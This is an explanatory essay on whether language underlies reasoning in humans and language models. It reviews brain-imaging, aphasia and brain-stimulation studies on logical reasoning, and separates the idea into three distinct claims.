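# Language as a shared substrate for reasoning in humans and language models, and how to test the idea

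## Three claims about language and reasoning

According to the hypothesis of language as a shared substrate for reasoning, people and language models (computer programs that learn to continue text) owe much of their general reasoning ability to linguistic representations. A substrate is the representations that reasoning operates on. Philosophers and psychologists have debated the claim about people for generations. The claim about machines is recent because no machine before the large language models of the 2020s could reason across enough subjects to make the comparison worthwhile.

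Engineers train these models mainly on text, and *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that the leading ones have matched or exceeded human performance on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics, programming and professional knowledge. So language seems rich enough to produce reasoning. Yet some people with almost no usable language reason well. Carruthers's *The cognitive functions of language* describes a man with severe aphasia, the loss of language ability after brain damage, whom the researcher Rosemary Varley studied in detail. He could not produce or understand sentences, had trouble with verbs, had lost words such as "belief" and "wants", and had little left but nouns. He still drove and managed the family finances. When testers explained the tasks with nouns and mime, he also passed tests of causal reasoning and of working out what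 another person falsely believes.

The two observations are compatible if language plays one role in reasoning but not another, so it is useful to split the hypothesis into parts.

### Language models, brain scans and aphasia

A language model is an artificial neural network, a web of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numerical weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list up through a stack of layers. At each layer a mechanism called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, in proportion to their relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the list for "it" comes to carry the information that "it" means the class. The list that the model holds at a given layer and position is a hidden state. From the last hidden state the network computes a probability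 for every possible next token,

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

and it generates text by choosing a token, adding it to the end and running again.

Training starts with weights that give useless predictions. The network predicts the next token of a real text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Developers repeat this over up to trillions of words, then train the model further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers. The strongest models also learn to write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before the answer.

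Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that a system trained to predict tokens can do nothing else, because a training objective does not describe the mechanism that training produces. Similarly, a model that takes in and produces words need not reason in words. Researchers investigate what its hidden states encode in two stages. First, they train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a feature from the hidden states, such as whether the subject of "The keys to the cabinet…" is singular or plural. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, so they then intervene by erasing or altering it. If the model starts to choose the wrong verb, that would show that it uses the information. Ablation, which switches off or replaces chosen units, is one such intervention.

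The most common tool for studying brains is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen and so tracks the firing of neurons only indirectly. When neurons in a patch of brain are more active, nearby vessels deliver more oxygen-rich blood than the cells use up. The scanner detects this change because oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood have different magnetic properties. The signal arrives a few seconds late and averages over small blocks of tissue, each holding a vast number of neurons. A single reading therefore means little, so researchers compare readings from different conditions. To find the areas that handle language, they commonly use a localizer, a short task in which a person reads sentences and then strings of made-up words. The areas that respond more to the sentences make up that person's language network, and the experimenter can then check whether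 those areas also respond during another task, such as a logic puzzle.

fMRI can show that an area is active during a task. It can't show that the task needs it, and for that researchers turn to patients. Aphasia ranges from mild trouble finding words to the near-total loss that Varley's patient suffered, and it is a messy natural experiment, since a stroke does not stop at the edge of the language areas. If a patient with aphasia reasons badly, the cause may be damage to something else. Good reasoning in a patient whose grammar has gone is much more telling. In this man speech and comprehension had failed in matching ways, which Carruthers takes as a sign that the damage had reached his knowledge of language itself, beyond the channels for hearing and speaking.

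### Reasoning, linguistic representation and the claims themselves

Philosophers disagree about how strictly to define reasoning. On Paul Boghossian's strict account, which Millière and Buckner discuss, a thinker reasons only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion, and it is doubtful that a model does this. Buckner has defended a more permissive notion of inference that covers animals judging by similarity. Nicholas Shea's distinction between two kinds of transition is more useful for comparing people with models. Some transitions depend on their particular content, as when a system has learned to put "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". Others follow a procedure that works the same way whatever the subject. The standard example is modus ponens, the step from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". Reasoning in the sense that matters for the comparison needs at least some such general procedures,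 though people also rely on content and are more willing to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion.

In deductive reasoning, the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. Inductive reasoning draws conclusions that the evidence makes likely. Cross-domain reasoning combines different kinds of knowledge in one inference. For example, working out that a friend will miss dinner because her train crosses a flooded valley requires some geography, some physics and some idea of what she will decide to do.

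A linguistic representation belongs to the capacity for producing and understanding meaningful strings of words. It consists of words and grammatical structure, so not every symbol qualifies. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) gives the example of nine objects, which a person can compress into the word "nine" or the numeral "9".

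The hypothesis combines three claims. The medium claim is that inference itself operates on words and grammatical structures. The working-notes claim is that producing words, silently, aloud or in writing, extends reasoning by storing intermediate results. The learning claim is that learning from language supplies abstractions that reasoning later uses, whatever format that reasoning takes. Each claim has stronger and weaker versions, because language might be necessary or merely useful, and for all reasoning or only some.

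### One problem under each claim

Suppose that if the boiler is running, the pipe is warm, and that the pipe is cold. It follows that the boiler is not running. Logicians call this pattern modus tollens, in which "if P then Q" and "not Q" together imply "not P". It is easy to confuse with the invalid inference from "the boiler is not running" to "the pipe is cold", which fails if the sun has warmed the pipe. A longer version adds a link: if the boiler is running, the pump turns; if the pump turns, the pipe is warm; the pipe is cold. The solver then has to infer that the pump is not turning before concluding that the boiler is not running.

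On the medium claim, a person who solves this problem uses a mental representation that has the grammar of the conditional sentence. An operation matches its second clause against "the pipe is not warm" and returns its first clause with "not" added. Someone who has lost the grammar of "if" and "not" should fail, even if she learned the rule by watching the boiler and checks the pipe with her hand. In a model, the hidden states that carry the inference would encode the words and clause structure of English or another language, and the units that handle grammar would perform the inference. Ablating those units should ruin the inference even when the problem is presented as a diagram.

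Suppose instead that only the working-notes claim is true. The person mutters "so the pump's off", and the sentence keeps that result available while she looks for the next rule, though she may have reached the result without words. According to Carruthers, the philosopher Andy Clark holds a view of this kind, in which a brain event carries the thought and could do so without any sentence, and the sentence then eases the load on memory. On this view, a person who lost the use of words should still solve the short problem but do worse on a long enough chain of reasoning. A model is limited differently, because one pass through the network has a fixed number of layers and so a fixed number of sequential steps. When the model writes "the pump is not turning", those tokens become input to the next pass, and the computation can continue from there. Millière and Buckner cite proofs that this lets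 a model solve some problems that no single pass could handle.

The learning claim is that language teaches a pattern of reasoning but need not be used to carry it out later. Years of hearing "if", "unless" and "but you said…" would have given a child the abstract idea of a condition and what follows when its consequence fails. As an adult, she could apply that idea to the boiler without words, even after a stroke had destroyed her grammar. Similarly, training on a huge number of written arguments would have given a model weights that implement the pattern, and its hidden states while reasoning about the boiler need not resemble English. Testing the claim requires changing what the learner is exposed to, and ablating grammar units after training would provide very little evidence.

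### Independence, and what "shared" adds

None of the claims entails another. The learning claim alone could be true of Varley's patient, who may have acquired concepts and habits of inference through language and then reasoned without it. The working-notes claim alone would be true of someone born with every logical concept she will ever need, who reasons with mental pictures and mutters her intermediate results. The medium claim alone would be true of a mind with inborn concepts and an inborn grammar that runs its inferences over grammatical structures below awareness and never forms an inner sentence. Mixed cases are easy to construct. If the person who mutters had learned her concepts from conversation, the working-notes and learning claims would be true without the medium claim. All three would be false of a mind that used language only to send and receive messages.

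The claims are logically distinct, but the evidence does not always separate them. If children who grow up without language reason poorly, they may lack concepts that language would have taught them, or they may lack the medium in which to reason. Carruthers makes this point about the finding that children with better language also do better on false-belief tests, a correlation we would expect even if language were only the channel through which children learn about minds. He distinguishes the diachronic role of language, in how a mind develops, from its synchronic role, in thinking as it happens. Intact reasoning in adults with aphasia is evidence about the synchronic role. It counts heavily against a strong medium claim but does not affect the learning claim.

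For language to be a shared substrate, the same claim must also be true of both people and models, and for the same reason. Suppose working notes help both, but inner speech helps people because their short-term memory loses information, while a chain of thought helps models because a single pass allows too few sequential steps. The similarity would then be slight. It would be greater if notes also let both store a result in a compact form that later steps can use.

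The learning claim is nearly empty for a model trained only on text, because whatever the model knows came from text. A more informative claim is that language supplies abstractions that a similar amount of other data would not. This comparative version is also the interesting one for humans, because everyone agrees that nobody acquires the concept of a neutrino without being told about it.

### Where the claims come from

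Vygotsky's *Thinking and Speech* (1934) is the usual starting point for the psychology of inner speech, though people often attribute to him a simpler view than he held. He thought that thinking and speech have separate roots. Small children pass through a stage of thinking before speech and a stage of speech before intellect, and the two join only in the course of development. He rejected both the behaviourist view that thought is speech minus sound and the Würzburg school's view that thought is independent of words. He considered inner speech a distinct function with its own abbreviated syntax, in which one word can carry a sense that would take many sentences to spell out. He also distinguished thought from inner speech. Someone who sees a barefoot boy in a blue shirt running down the street grasps the scene all at once, but has to break it into parts to put it into speech. Vygotsky wrote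 that thought is "not expressed but completed in the word". On this view, words do more than label finished thoughts, but a plain medium claim is also ruled out, since he insisted that the units of thought and of speech do not coincide.

Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975) revived a much older idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, William of Ockham had worked out a systematic theory of mental language around 1323. Fodor likewise held that a person who draws an inference passes through a series of mental sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* stresses that these sentences are not in a spoken language such as English or Russian. One of Fodor's arguments is that a finite stock of parts, with rules for combining them, would explain how people can in principle think endlessly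 many thoughts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this structure with "the wave crashed on the beach" and "the wave receded on the beach", two thoughts with the same form and one different part. Fodor also argued that a child learning what a word means has to represent the meaning somehow, and so must already have a medium to represent it in.

If that second argument is sound, it undercuts the medium claim and much of the learning claim, because a child would need the basic concepts before learning the words for them. Fodor's theory also implies that finding parts and grammar-like rules in reasoning, whether in a brain or a network, is not enough to establish the medium claim. Such a finding is evidence for something like a language, but the medium claim requires words and grammar of the kind people speak.

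Daniel Dennett took nearly the opposite view. In 1991 he described the "Joycean machine", a step-by-step style of thinking that runs on a stream of natural language and that culture installs in a brain built for other things. This comes close to accepting all three claims. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), he emphasized learning. He argued that words are tools for the mind, much as scissors are tools for the hand, and that a tool's user benefits from the thinking its designer has already done. Through language, each brain benefits from the cognitive work of others. Later writers quote his conjecture in *Kinds of Minds* (1996) that adding language to a mind may change it so much that "calling them both minds is a mistake". He offered this as a possibility to consider, "whether or not in the end we rule it out", and did not specify which role language plays. A very strong learning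 claim would be enough to make the conjecture true.

Carruthers, writing in 2002, did the most to separate the claims. He began with how much people seem to talk to themselves. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt had given volunteers headphones that bleeped at random intervals and asked them to note what was in their minds at each bleep. They reported inner speech in 7 to 80 per cent of the sampled moments, depending on the person, and most reported it in more than half. The samples were small, and Carruthers allowed that volunteers may have put wordless thoughts into words afterwards because they assumed that thought is verbal. Even an accurate count would not show what inner speech does.

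Most cognitive scientists of the time took language to be a specialised system for input and output, and inferred that it has no part in reasoning. Carruthers rejected this inference by comparing language with vision. Someone asked what shape the capital letter A encloses will probably picture the letter and see a triangle, so a specialised visual system can serve reasoning, and the language system might too. He proposed a limited medium claim. On this view, the mind has separate systems for objects, other minds, places and so on, and people need grammatical structure to combine the outputs of these systems in one thought. Most thinking within a single domain needs no language, and the structures that combine domains can be unconscious, without the imagined sound of a sentence. The proposal therefore predicts that cross-domain reasoning should collapse without grammar.

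In reply, Hampton (2002) objected that people sometimes integrate knowledge across domains without language, and sometimes fail to integrate it even when the thoughts are in words. He preferred a more traditional role for language, as the means by which cultures develop and pass on abstract knowledge and reasoning skills. His view includes the learning claim but not the medium claim, and much of the present debate is about the same distinction.

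Fedorenko and colleagues reject the medium claim for adult humans and regard language mainly as a tool for communication that transmits knowledge between people. In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) accept the learning claim for both people and models, but add that this does not make language the medium of thought. In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2024) argues that natural language is a medium of thought for current AI systems and leaves the human case open. Part of his explanation, that text is compact enough to train on, would support the learning claim equally well.

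## Does adult reasoning use the brain's language network?

If adults reason in words and grammar, the brain areas that process them should become more active during reasoning, and people who have lost those areas should reason badly. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested both predictions by giving logic puzzles to healthy adults in a scanner and to two men with severe aphasia. The language areas barely responded to the extra reasoning, and the two men did about as well as people without brain damage. This is strong evidence against the medium claim, though it covers some kinds of reasoning much better than others.

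### Finding one person's language network

The language areas lie in slightly different places in different people, and some of them border on areas that respond to almost any difficult task. Averaging twenty brains at one anatomical location therefore mixes one person's language tissue with another's general-purpose tissue. A localizer avoids this by finding the language areas in each person separately, using the difference between the brain's responses to sentences and to made-up words.

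*The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* (Gao, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this task in which volunteers read twelve-word sentences, shown one word every 0.4 seconds, and pronounceable nonwords such as "knornepts gowled tror chovying". Both require volunteers to look at letters and sound them out, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. The researchers divide the brain image into voxels, small cubes about 2 millimetres across, and subtract each voxel's response to nonwords from its response to sentences. They then search five broad regions of the left frontal and temporal lobes, taken from a map of 220 earlier participants, and keep the 10 per cent of voxels in each region with the most reliable difference. They choose the voxels with one part of the data and measure responses in another, so that they don't mistake chance fluctuations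 for a real difference.

Gao and colleagues checked the method on 52 people with six versions of the task. To compare two sets of voxels, A and B, they used the Dice coefficient,

2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

which is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they share nothing. Two runs of the same version in one person gave 0.59 on average, and two different versions in one person gave 0.50. Two people doing the same version gave only 0.13, so one person's map is a poor guide to another's language areas. Under every version, the network responded far more to sentences than to nonwords, even when people had nothing to do except press a button at the end. It responded somewhat more strongly when they had to answer questions about the meaning. But giving people a real task during reading also activated the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain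 that respond to many kinds of difficult task.

This may explain some of the disagreement in older work. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* (Coetzee, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) lists several imaging studies in which deduction activated the left inferior frontal gyrus, a part of the frontal lobe that contains Broca's area and that textbooks associate with language. Language areas and multiple demand areas lie close together there, so without a localizer it is hard to tell whether the activity came from processing grammar or from general mental effort.

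### Three kinds of puzzle in the scanner

Kean and colleagues scanned 29 adults. Everyone did a language localizer and a spatial memory task that locates the multiple demand network. In the memory task, they had to remember the positions of either four or eight squares in a grid. Smaller groups then did the reasoning tasks. In each task, the researchers compared brain activity in a condition that needs more reasoning with activity in a similar condition that needs less. Subtracting one from the other removes the activity due to whatever the two conditions share, such as seeing the screen and pressing buttons.

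Seventeen people did rule induction. They saw one list of digits turn into another, such as 5, 7 becoming 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule. Over eight problems, they tested their guesses on new lists and got feedback. A diagram then revealed the rule, and they applied it to two more lists. The 40 rules included adding 2 to every number, deleting repeated numbers and rotating the list by three places. Subtracting the brain response during application from the response during the first eight problems isolates the work of discovering a rule.

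Twenty-three people judged syllogisms, each with two premises and a conclusion. The easy ones used modus ponens, as in "If the block is large, it is not yellow. The block is large. So it is not yellow." The hard ones used modus tollens, the pattern of the boiler problem, as in "If the block is large, it is not yellow. The block is yellow. So it is not large." In half of the syllogisms, nonwords replaced the content words, as in "If the tep is ag".

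In the matrix task, which used no words or numbers, 17 people looked at four geometric patterns and picked the one that did not belong. In the hard version, they had to work out a relation between the patterns. In the easy version, three shapes were the same and one was visibly different.

The table gives Kean and colleagues' estimates of the language network's responses, in per cent change of the fMRI signal relative to looking at a cross on an empty screen. The two numbers in each row add up to the total response in the more demanding condition.

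| Comparison | Response in the baseline condition | Added by the more demanding condition | P-value of the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading sentences rather than nonwords | 0.74 | 1.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Discovering a rule rather than applying it | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Modus tollens rather than modus ponens | 1.94 | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Hard rather than easy patterns | −0.22 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Discovering a rule increased the language network's response, but only by about a sixth as much as sentences did. The total response while people searched for a rule was 0.40, less than the network's response to meaningless nonwords. A little silent talking ("maybe it's reversed") could produce an effect of this size, which would fit the working-notes claim. Harder syllogisms and harder patterns did not reliably change the network's response, although people were slower and less accurate on them.

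The extra activity appeared outside the language network. Rule induction and hard patterns strongly engaged the multiple demand network. Surprisingly, harder syllogisms did not, and a whole-brain search found other frontal and parietal areas that responded more to modus tollens than to modus ponens. Hope Kean and others studied these areas further in *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* (2025). They describe a frontal network distinct from the language and multiple demand networks, and from the networks for reasoning about physical objects and about people. It responds during deduction, induction, matrix problems, multiplication and division.

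This evidence is consistent with Fodor's language of thought, which was never supposed to be English. Kean and colleagues favour a descendant of that theory, in which thoughts are like small computer programs that operate on concepts and can represent probabilities. They also suggest that the brain might keep logic apart from language because sentences are too ambiguous for reliable inference. For example, "All the pipes are not warm" can mean that none is warm or that some are not, and a reasoner has to settle which is meant before drawing any conclusion. But the scans do not show what format the reasoning areas use. Reasoners might instead build something like a spatial model of the problem, as another long-standing theory holds.

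### Two men without grammar

A brain area can show little activity on a scan and still be necessary for a task, so Kean and colleagues also tested two men with large injuries to the left frontal and temporal lobes. S.A., aged 78, lost his language at 45 after an infection beneath the skull, and researchers have worked with him for more than three decades. G.S., aged 50, had a stroke at 48. Both scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar. They had great trouble with sentences like "The diver splashed the dolphin", where either could have splashed the other and only the word order shows which one did.

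The men did the rule-induction task on paper, over several sessions. S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. solved 39 of 40. Neither differed significantly from 40 controls of similar age, who each attempted ten rules. According to the McGovern Institute's *Separating logic and language* (2026), the men could convey the rules they had found with gestures or a sketch. Both also took the matrix section of a standard intelligence test, in which the person chooses the missing piece of a pattern. S.A. got 25 of 30, which is 2.3 standard deviations above average for his age, and G.S. got 26, which is 1.8 above average for his.

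A statistical comparison of one patient with a control group can detect only a large deficit, so the rule-induction scores do not rule out a slight one. The matrix scores make a hidden deficit less likely. Both men may have been even better at such puzzles before they fell ill, but a person whose reasoning depended on grammar should not be able to score far above average after losing it.

### Reasoning without language, and language without reasoning

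Fedorenko and colleagues had already argued that language and thought show a double dissociation, meaning that each can be impaired while the other is spared. Researchers look for both patterns because one alone is ambiguous. If patients lost language but kept arithmetic, the arithmetic test might have been easier, or arithmetic might be more resistant to damage of any kind. Patients who lost arithmetic but kept language rule out both explanations.

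Several other results resemble Kean's and suggest that people can reason without language. Arithmetic and algebra engage the multiple demand network and leave the language network almost inactive, and some people with severe aphasia can still solve mathematical problems. Understanding computer code also depends mainly on the multiple demand network, which is more surprising because code has a vocabulary and a strict syntax, and programmers read it. Thinking about what other people believe engages a third network. Kean and colleagues cite a patient with severely impaired grammar who could still work out what one person thinks another believes, although English normally expresses such a thought with one clause inside another.

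Fedorenko and colleagues cite two kinds of evidence that language can be spared when reasoning is impaired. People with genetic conditions such as Williams syndrome have intellectual disabilities but close to typical language, and some patients reason worse after brain damage while their language appears intact. Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, provide evidence of this second kind on a much larger scale. They recruited 247 patients, each with damage from a tumour or stroke on one side of the brain, and 81 healthy controls. Their analogy test asked which of two sets of coloured numbers followed the same abstract rule as a third set. Their deduction test asked questions such as whether Lucy is braver than Rebecca, given that Lucy is braver than Samantha and Samantha is braver than Rebecca. Some questions could not be answered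 from the premises, and the patient had to notice this.

Patients with damage to the right frontal lobe did worst. They averaged 63 per cent correct on analogies, compared with 73 per cent for patients with left frontal damage and 79 per cent for controls. They averaged 48 per cent on the deductions without a definite answer, compared with 66 per cent for the left frontal patients and 76 per cent for controls. The groups did not differ significantly in naming objects or understanding grammar, so the right frontal patients could presumably read the questions. When Mole and colleagues mapped which damaged areas went with poor scores, they found that poor scores on analogy, deduction and a test of fluid intelligence were all associated with damage to the right frontal lobe. The method could also detect a contribution from the left side, since it gave strongly left-sided maps in the same patients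 for two other tests, one of which asked for as many words as possible beginning with S.

These results do not rule out a role for the left frontal lobe. Patients with left frontal damage also scored lower on average than controls on deduction (76 against 83 per cent), and on questions with a definite answer they did not differ significantly from patients with right frontal damage. Comparisons such as "braver than" are also easy to picture along a line, and Mole and colleagues allow that left frontal areas may matter for other kinds of deduction, including those with "if" and "then". The results also do not fit the usual account of the multiple demand network very well, because that network includes parietal areas on both sides, but patients with damage behind the frontal lobes had no significant impairment on either test.

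The two halves of the double dissociation carry very different weight as evidence against the medium claim. Even if language is the medium of inference, a person with perfect language could still reason badly because of poor attention or memory. Cases of poor reasoning with good language therefore refute only the idea that language is sufficient for reasoning, which few people hold. The case against the medium claim rests on people like S.A. and G.S.

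### Disrupting Broca's area and deducing from silent scenes

Researchers can also test whether a task needs a brain area by briefly disrupting that area in healthy people. Coetzee and colleagues did this with 600 magnetic pulses over 40 seconds, which usually dampen activity in the tissue below for at least half an hour. On separate days, they targeted three areas in each of 15 volunteers: part of Broca's area, a medial frontal area that earlier scans had linked to deduction, and a visual area as a control. Before and after the pulses, the volunteers judged whether pairs of sentences described the same state of affairs. Some judgments depended on grammar, as with "Y gave X to Z" and "X was given Z by Y". Others depended on logic, such as whether "If Y or X then not Z" was equivalent to a statement that Z rules out both X and Y.

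After the pulses to Broca's area, accuracy on the grammar pairs fell by 5.3 per cent of its starting value and accuracy on the logic pairs rose by 12.1 per cent. The difference was significant, but much of it came from the improvement in logic, which may be due to practice, since most scores rose during a session. The comparison between places is more convincing. Performance on the grammar pairs was significantly worse after pulses to Broca's area than after pulses elsewhere (p = 0.012), but performance on the logic pairs was not (p = 0.68). Pulses to the medial frontal area produced the opposite pattern, but it was not significant. The experiment was small, and pulses to the control area unexpectedly made people worse at spotting ungrammatical sentences. Coetzee and colleagues also aimed at Broca's area using coordinates from an earlier study, without a localizer, so they may have missed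 some people's language areas.

In *Partially dissociative role of the left inferior frontal gyrus*, Fresnoza, Büsche and colleagues (2024) passed a weak electric current through the scalp over the left inferior frontal gyrus of 20 people for ten minutes. Positive current slowed their responses to easy deductive arguments, which seems to suggest that the area does contribute to deduction. But if the area carried out deductions, one would expect the current to slow responses to hard arguments at least as much, and Fresnoza and colleagues had predicted a larger effect on those. The arguments were written German sentences, so slower reading would produce the same delay, and the delay would be easier to detect in arguments that take little time to solve.

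It is difficult to separate reading from reasoning when problems are presented in sentences. In *Seeing inferences*, Martín-Salguero, Reverberi and colleagues (2023) used short silent films instead. Each film showed two objects, such as a snake and a ball, whose tops looked identical. Both went behind a screen, and a cup scooped up one of them so that only its top was visible. If the snake then came out, the viewer could infer that the ball was in the cup. In matched films, the viewer had already seen which object went into the cup, so didn't need to infer it.

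Martín-Salguero and colleagues tracked the eyes of 28 adults and scanned the brains of 20 others as they viewed scenes. Nobody had asked the viewers to reason, but their pupils widened more, a common sign of mental effort, when the scene allowed an inference. Areas in the left frontal and parietal lobes also became more active then, and these resembled the areas earlier studies had found for deduction from sentences. Parts of the left inferior frontal gyrus were more active when no inference was needed. The researchers conclude that people represent the logical form of a situation in much the same way whether they see it or read about it.

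This is good evidence that people can make deductions without being given a problem in words, but weaker evidence about whether they use the language network to do it. Martín-Salguero and colleagues took their language regions from published coordinates and acknowledge that they should have located them in each person. Viewers might also have silently named the ball when the snake appeared. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment while viewers do a verbal task, which would make such naming harder.

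### Problems with the subtraction and other gaps

The syllogism result is the weakest part of Kean's imaging evidence. The language network responded strongly to both kinds of syllogism, at about 1.9, which is not far below its response of 2.3 to ordinary sentences. Kean and colleagues attribute this to reading, because nobody can solve a written syllogism without parsing it. But suppose that the response is the sum of a reading component R and an inference component I. If the two kinds of syllogism need the same amount of reading, then

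hard − easy = (R + I_hard) − (R + I_easy) = I_hard − I_easy.

A difference near zero means that the two inference components are about equal. Both could be zero, as Kean and colleagues believe. Both could also be large, if the language network carries out the two inferences with similar activity and the extra difficulty of modus tollens arises elsewhere in the brain. The result shows that harder deduction adds no measurable activity in the language network, but easy deduction could still use that network.

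There are reasons to think that the inference component is small. If the medium claim is right, modus tollens should produce extra activity in the language network, because the reasoner has to add or remove a "not" and the network generally responds more to sentences that are harder to process. Syllogisms also produced no more activity than sentences with no logic in them. This comparison isn't decisive, though, because the syllogisms repeated a few simple words. Reading them might have needed less activity than reading varied sentences, so some of the activity could have come from inference. Half of the syllogisms contained nonwords, and these produced as strong a response as the ones with real words, even though grammatical sentences made of nonwords had produced a weaker response than real sentences in earlier studies. Kean and colleagues suggest that people ignored the meanings in both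 cases, treated the words as variables and passed the structure on to a reasoning system. A supporter of the medium claim could reply that the language network was doing the reasoning.

A better comparison would use the same syllogisms twice, asking participants once to judge the conclusion and once to do a task that requires reading but no inference. According to Kean and colleagues, an experiment by Martin Monti's group in 2009 came close. It compared logical inference with inference about who did what to whom, and measured each against checking whether the sentences were well formed. Some areas near the traditional language regions responded more to the grammatical inferences, and other areas to the logical ones. But grammatical judgements of this kind also engage areas that respond to general effort, so even this separation is hard to interpret.

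The objection mostly doesn't apply to rule induction and matrix puzzles, because the language network's total response to them was low, at 0.40 and −0.07. The baseline could hide some inner speech, but not much compared with the effect of reading a sentence. People who stare at a cross may talk to themselves, and a zero response would then mean only that they did so equally during the puzzles. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* (2025), an fMRI study with native signers, suggests that a test with non-verbal materials may still involve language internally, such as one in which people arrange pictures into a story. This is a reasonable concern about stories, but if it applied to matrix puzzles, S.A. and G.S. should have found them difficult.

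fMRI could also miss a contribution that lasted only a fraction of a second at the moment of inference, and Kean and colleagues say that electrodes inside the skull might detect it. The patients are helpful here, because even a brief contribution should be missed if reasoning depends on it.

The patient evidence is limited to two people, because such severe loss of language is rare and patients with milder loss might reason with whatever language they had left. One clear case is enough to refute the claim that reasoning requires grammar, but it is harder to infer from these patients how healthy people reason. G.S. had lived with aphasia for two years and S.A. for thirty-three, and either could have learned a new way to solve problems. The scans of healthy adults make this explanation less plausible. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language*,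 quotes Kean as saying that either method alone leaves other explanations open. Some group studies of aphasia and some experiments that block inner speech have found impaired reasoning, but Kean and colleagues dispute what those results mean.

The two methods support each other for rule induction and matrix puzzles, but not for deduction with "if" and "not". The men with aphasia never attempted the syllogisms, which they could not have understood, and the subtraction objection applies to the scans of healthy people solving them. Matrix puzzles involve some deduction, since the solver has to eliminate wrong options, but they mix it with induction. So the evidence against the medium claim is suggestive but incomplete for problems like the one about the boiler. Kean and colleagues call for purely deductive tasks without words.

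Their puzzles also hardly test Carruthers's more limited claim, that people need grammar to combine knowledge from different domains. Finding the rule behind a list of digits requires no knowledge of trains, valleys or a friend's habits. Fedorenko and colleagues think the wider evidence from aphasia counts against this claim too, since patients with severe aphasia can reason about causes, other people's beliefs and the layout of places. But a patient could pass a separate test of each ability and still have trouble combining them in a single inference.

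Evidence from adults who lose language doesn't affect the learning claim, because they had years to learn from other people's sentences first. S.A. had 45 years before he lost his language, and G.S. had 48.

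## When losing or blocking words impairs human reasoning

S.A. and G.S. reasoned well without grammar, but results from larger groups of patients are more mixed. Since the 1960s, many studies have found that people with aphasia do badly on puzzles that require no speech, and that those with more severe aphasia often do worse. Healthy adults also do worse on some tasks while repeating a word. These findings are the main reasons to think that words matter to adult reasoning. Most of this evidence supports the working-notes claim, and the part that could support the medium claim concerns word meanings, not grammar.

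### Card sorting and picture stories

Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, analysed the test scores of people who had had a stroke in the left half of the brain. In one test, 81 patients sorted cards showing one to four coloured shapes. They had to work out whether to sort by colour, shape or number using only the examiner's answers of "correct" or "incorrect". After a number of trials, the examiner changed the rule without warning, and the patient had to find the new one. The 46 patients with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of 6 possible sorts, compared with 4.4 for the 35 without. Scores rose with language comprehension (r = 0.46), but had no significant relation to fluency, naming or the ability to repeat sentences.

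The kind of aphasia made a large difference. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and with poor grammar, but usually understand single words. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently without making much sense, and may not understand even single words. Transcortical sensory aphasia resembles Wernicke's, except that patients can repeat what they hear. None of the seven patients with Wernicke's or transcortical sensory aphasia completed more than one sort, though 70 per cent of all the patients completed at least two. Many patients with Broca's aphasia did well, and those who did poorly also had worse comprehension.

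In a second test, 60 stroke patients arranged pictures so that they told a story, such as the stages of cooking a meal. Those with aphasia scored 35 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for those without. On a task that takes less reasoning, finding the missing part of a drawing, the two groups scored 49 and 69 per cent. After adjusting for age, education, time since the stroke and the size of the injury, Baldo and colleagues found a significant difference between the groups only on the story task. They concluded that language supports reasoning.

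The card-sorting result is fairly strong, but the story result isn't. The two gaps, of 26 and 20 points, are similar, and Baldo and colleagues report no test of whether they differ. By the published norms, more of the patients with aphasia were clearly impaired at finding missing parts (18.9 per cent) than at arranging stories (13.5 per cent). One patient with Wernicke's aphasia scored 70 per cent on the story task, above the average for patients without aphasia. The group's earlier work on matrix puzzles is better evidence. Patients with aphasia had disproportionate trouble with items that required working out relations, compared with items that only required continuing a visual pattern, and the difference was significant.

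### Damage to neighbouring areas

Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke can damage language areas and reasoning areas together because they lie close to each other. A large stroke would then tend to harm both abilities, even if neither depends on the other. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for injury size. This was necessary because the average injury in the story task was 136 cubic centimetres in patients with aphasia and 32 in the others. But two injuries of equal size can destroy different tissue, so the adjustment doesn't answer the objection. Poor scores on the relational matrix items were associated with damage to the rear of the left temporal lobe, which is important for language. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that separate networks for language and reasoning might overlap there.

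Brain damage in general is a less plausible explanation. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* (Gainotti, 2021) reviews a long series of experiments in which De Renzi and others compared aphasic patients with people who had damage on the right side of the brain. The aphasic patients did badly at connecting two features of an object, for instance when giving a drawing its proper colour. The patients with right-sided damage had more trouble with demanding perceptual tasks, such as telling meaningless sounds apart. Gainotti and his co-workers proposed that the non-verbal problems in aphasia are linked much more to the loss of word meanings than to the loss of speech sounds.

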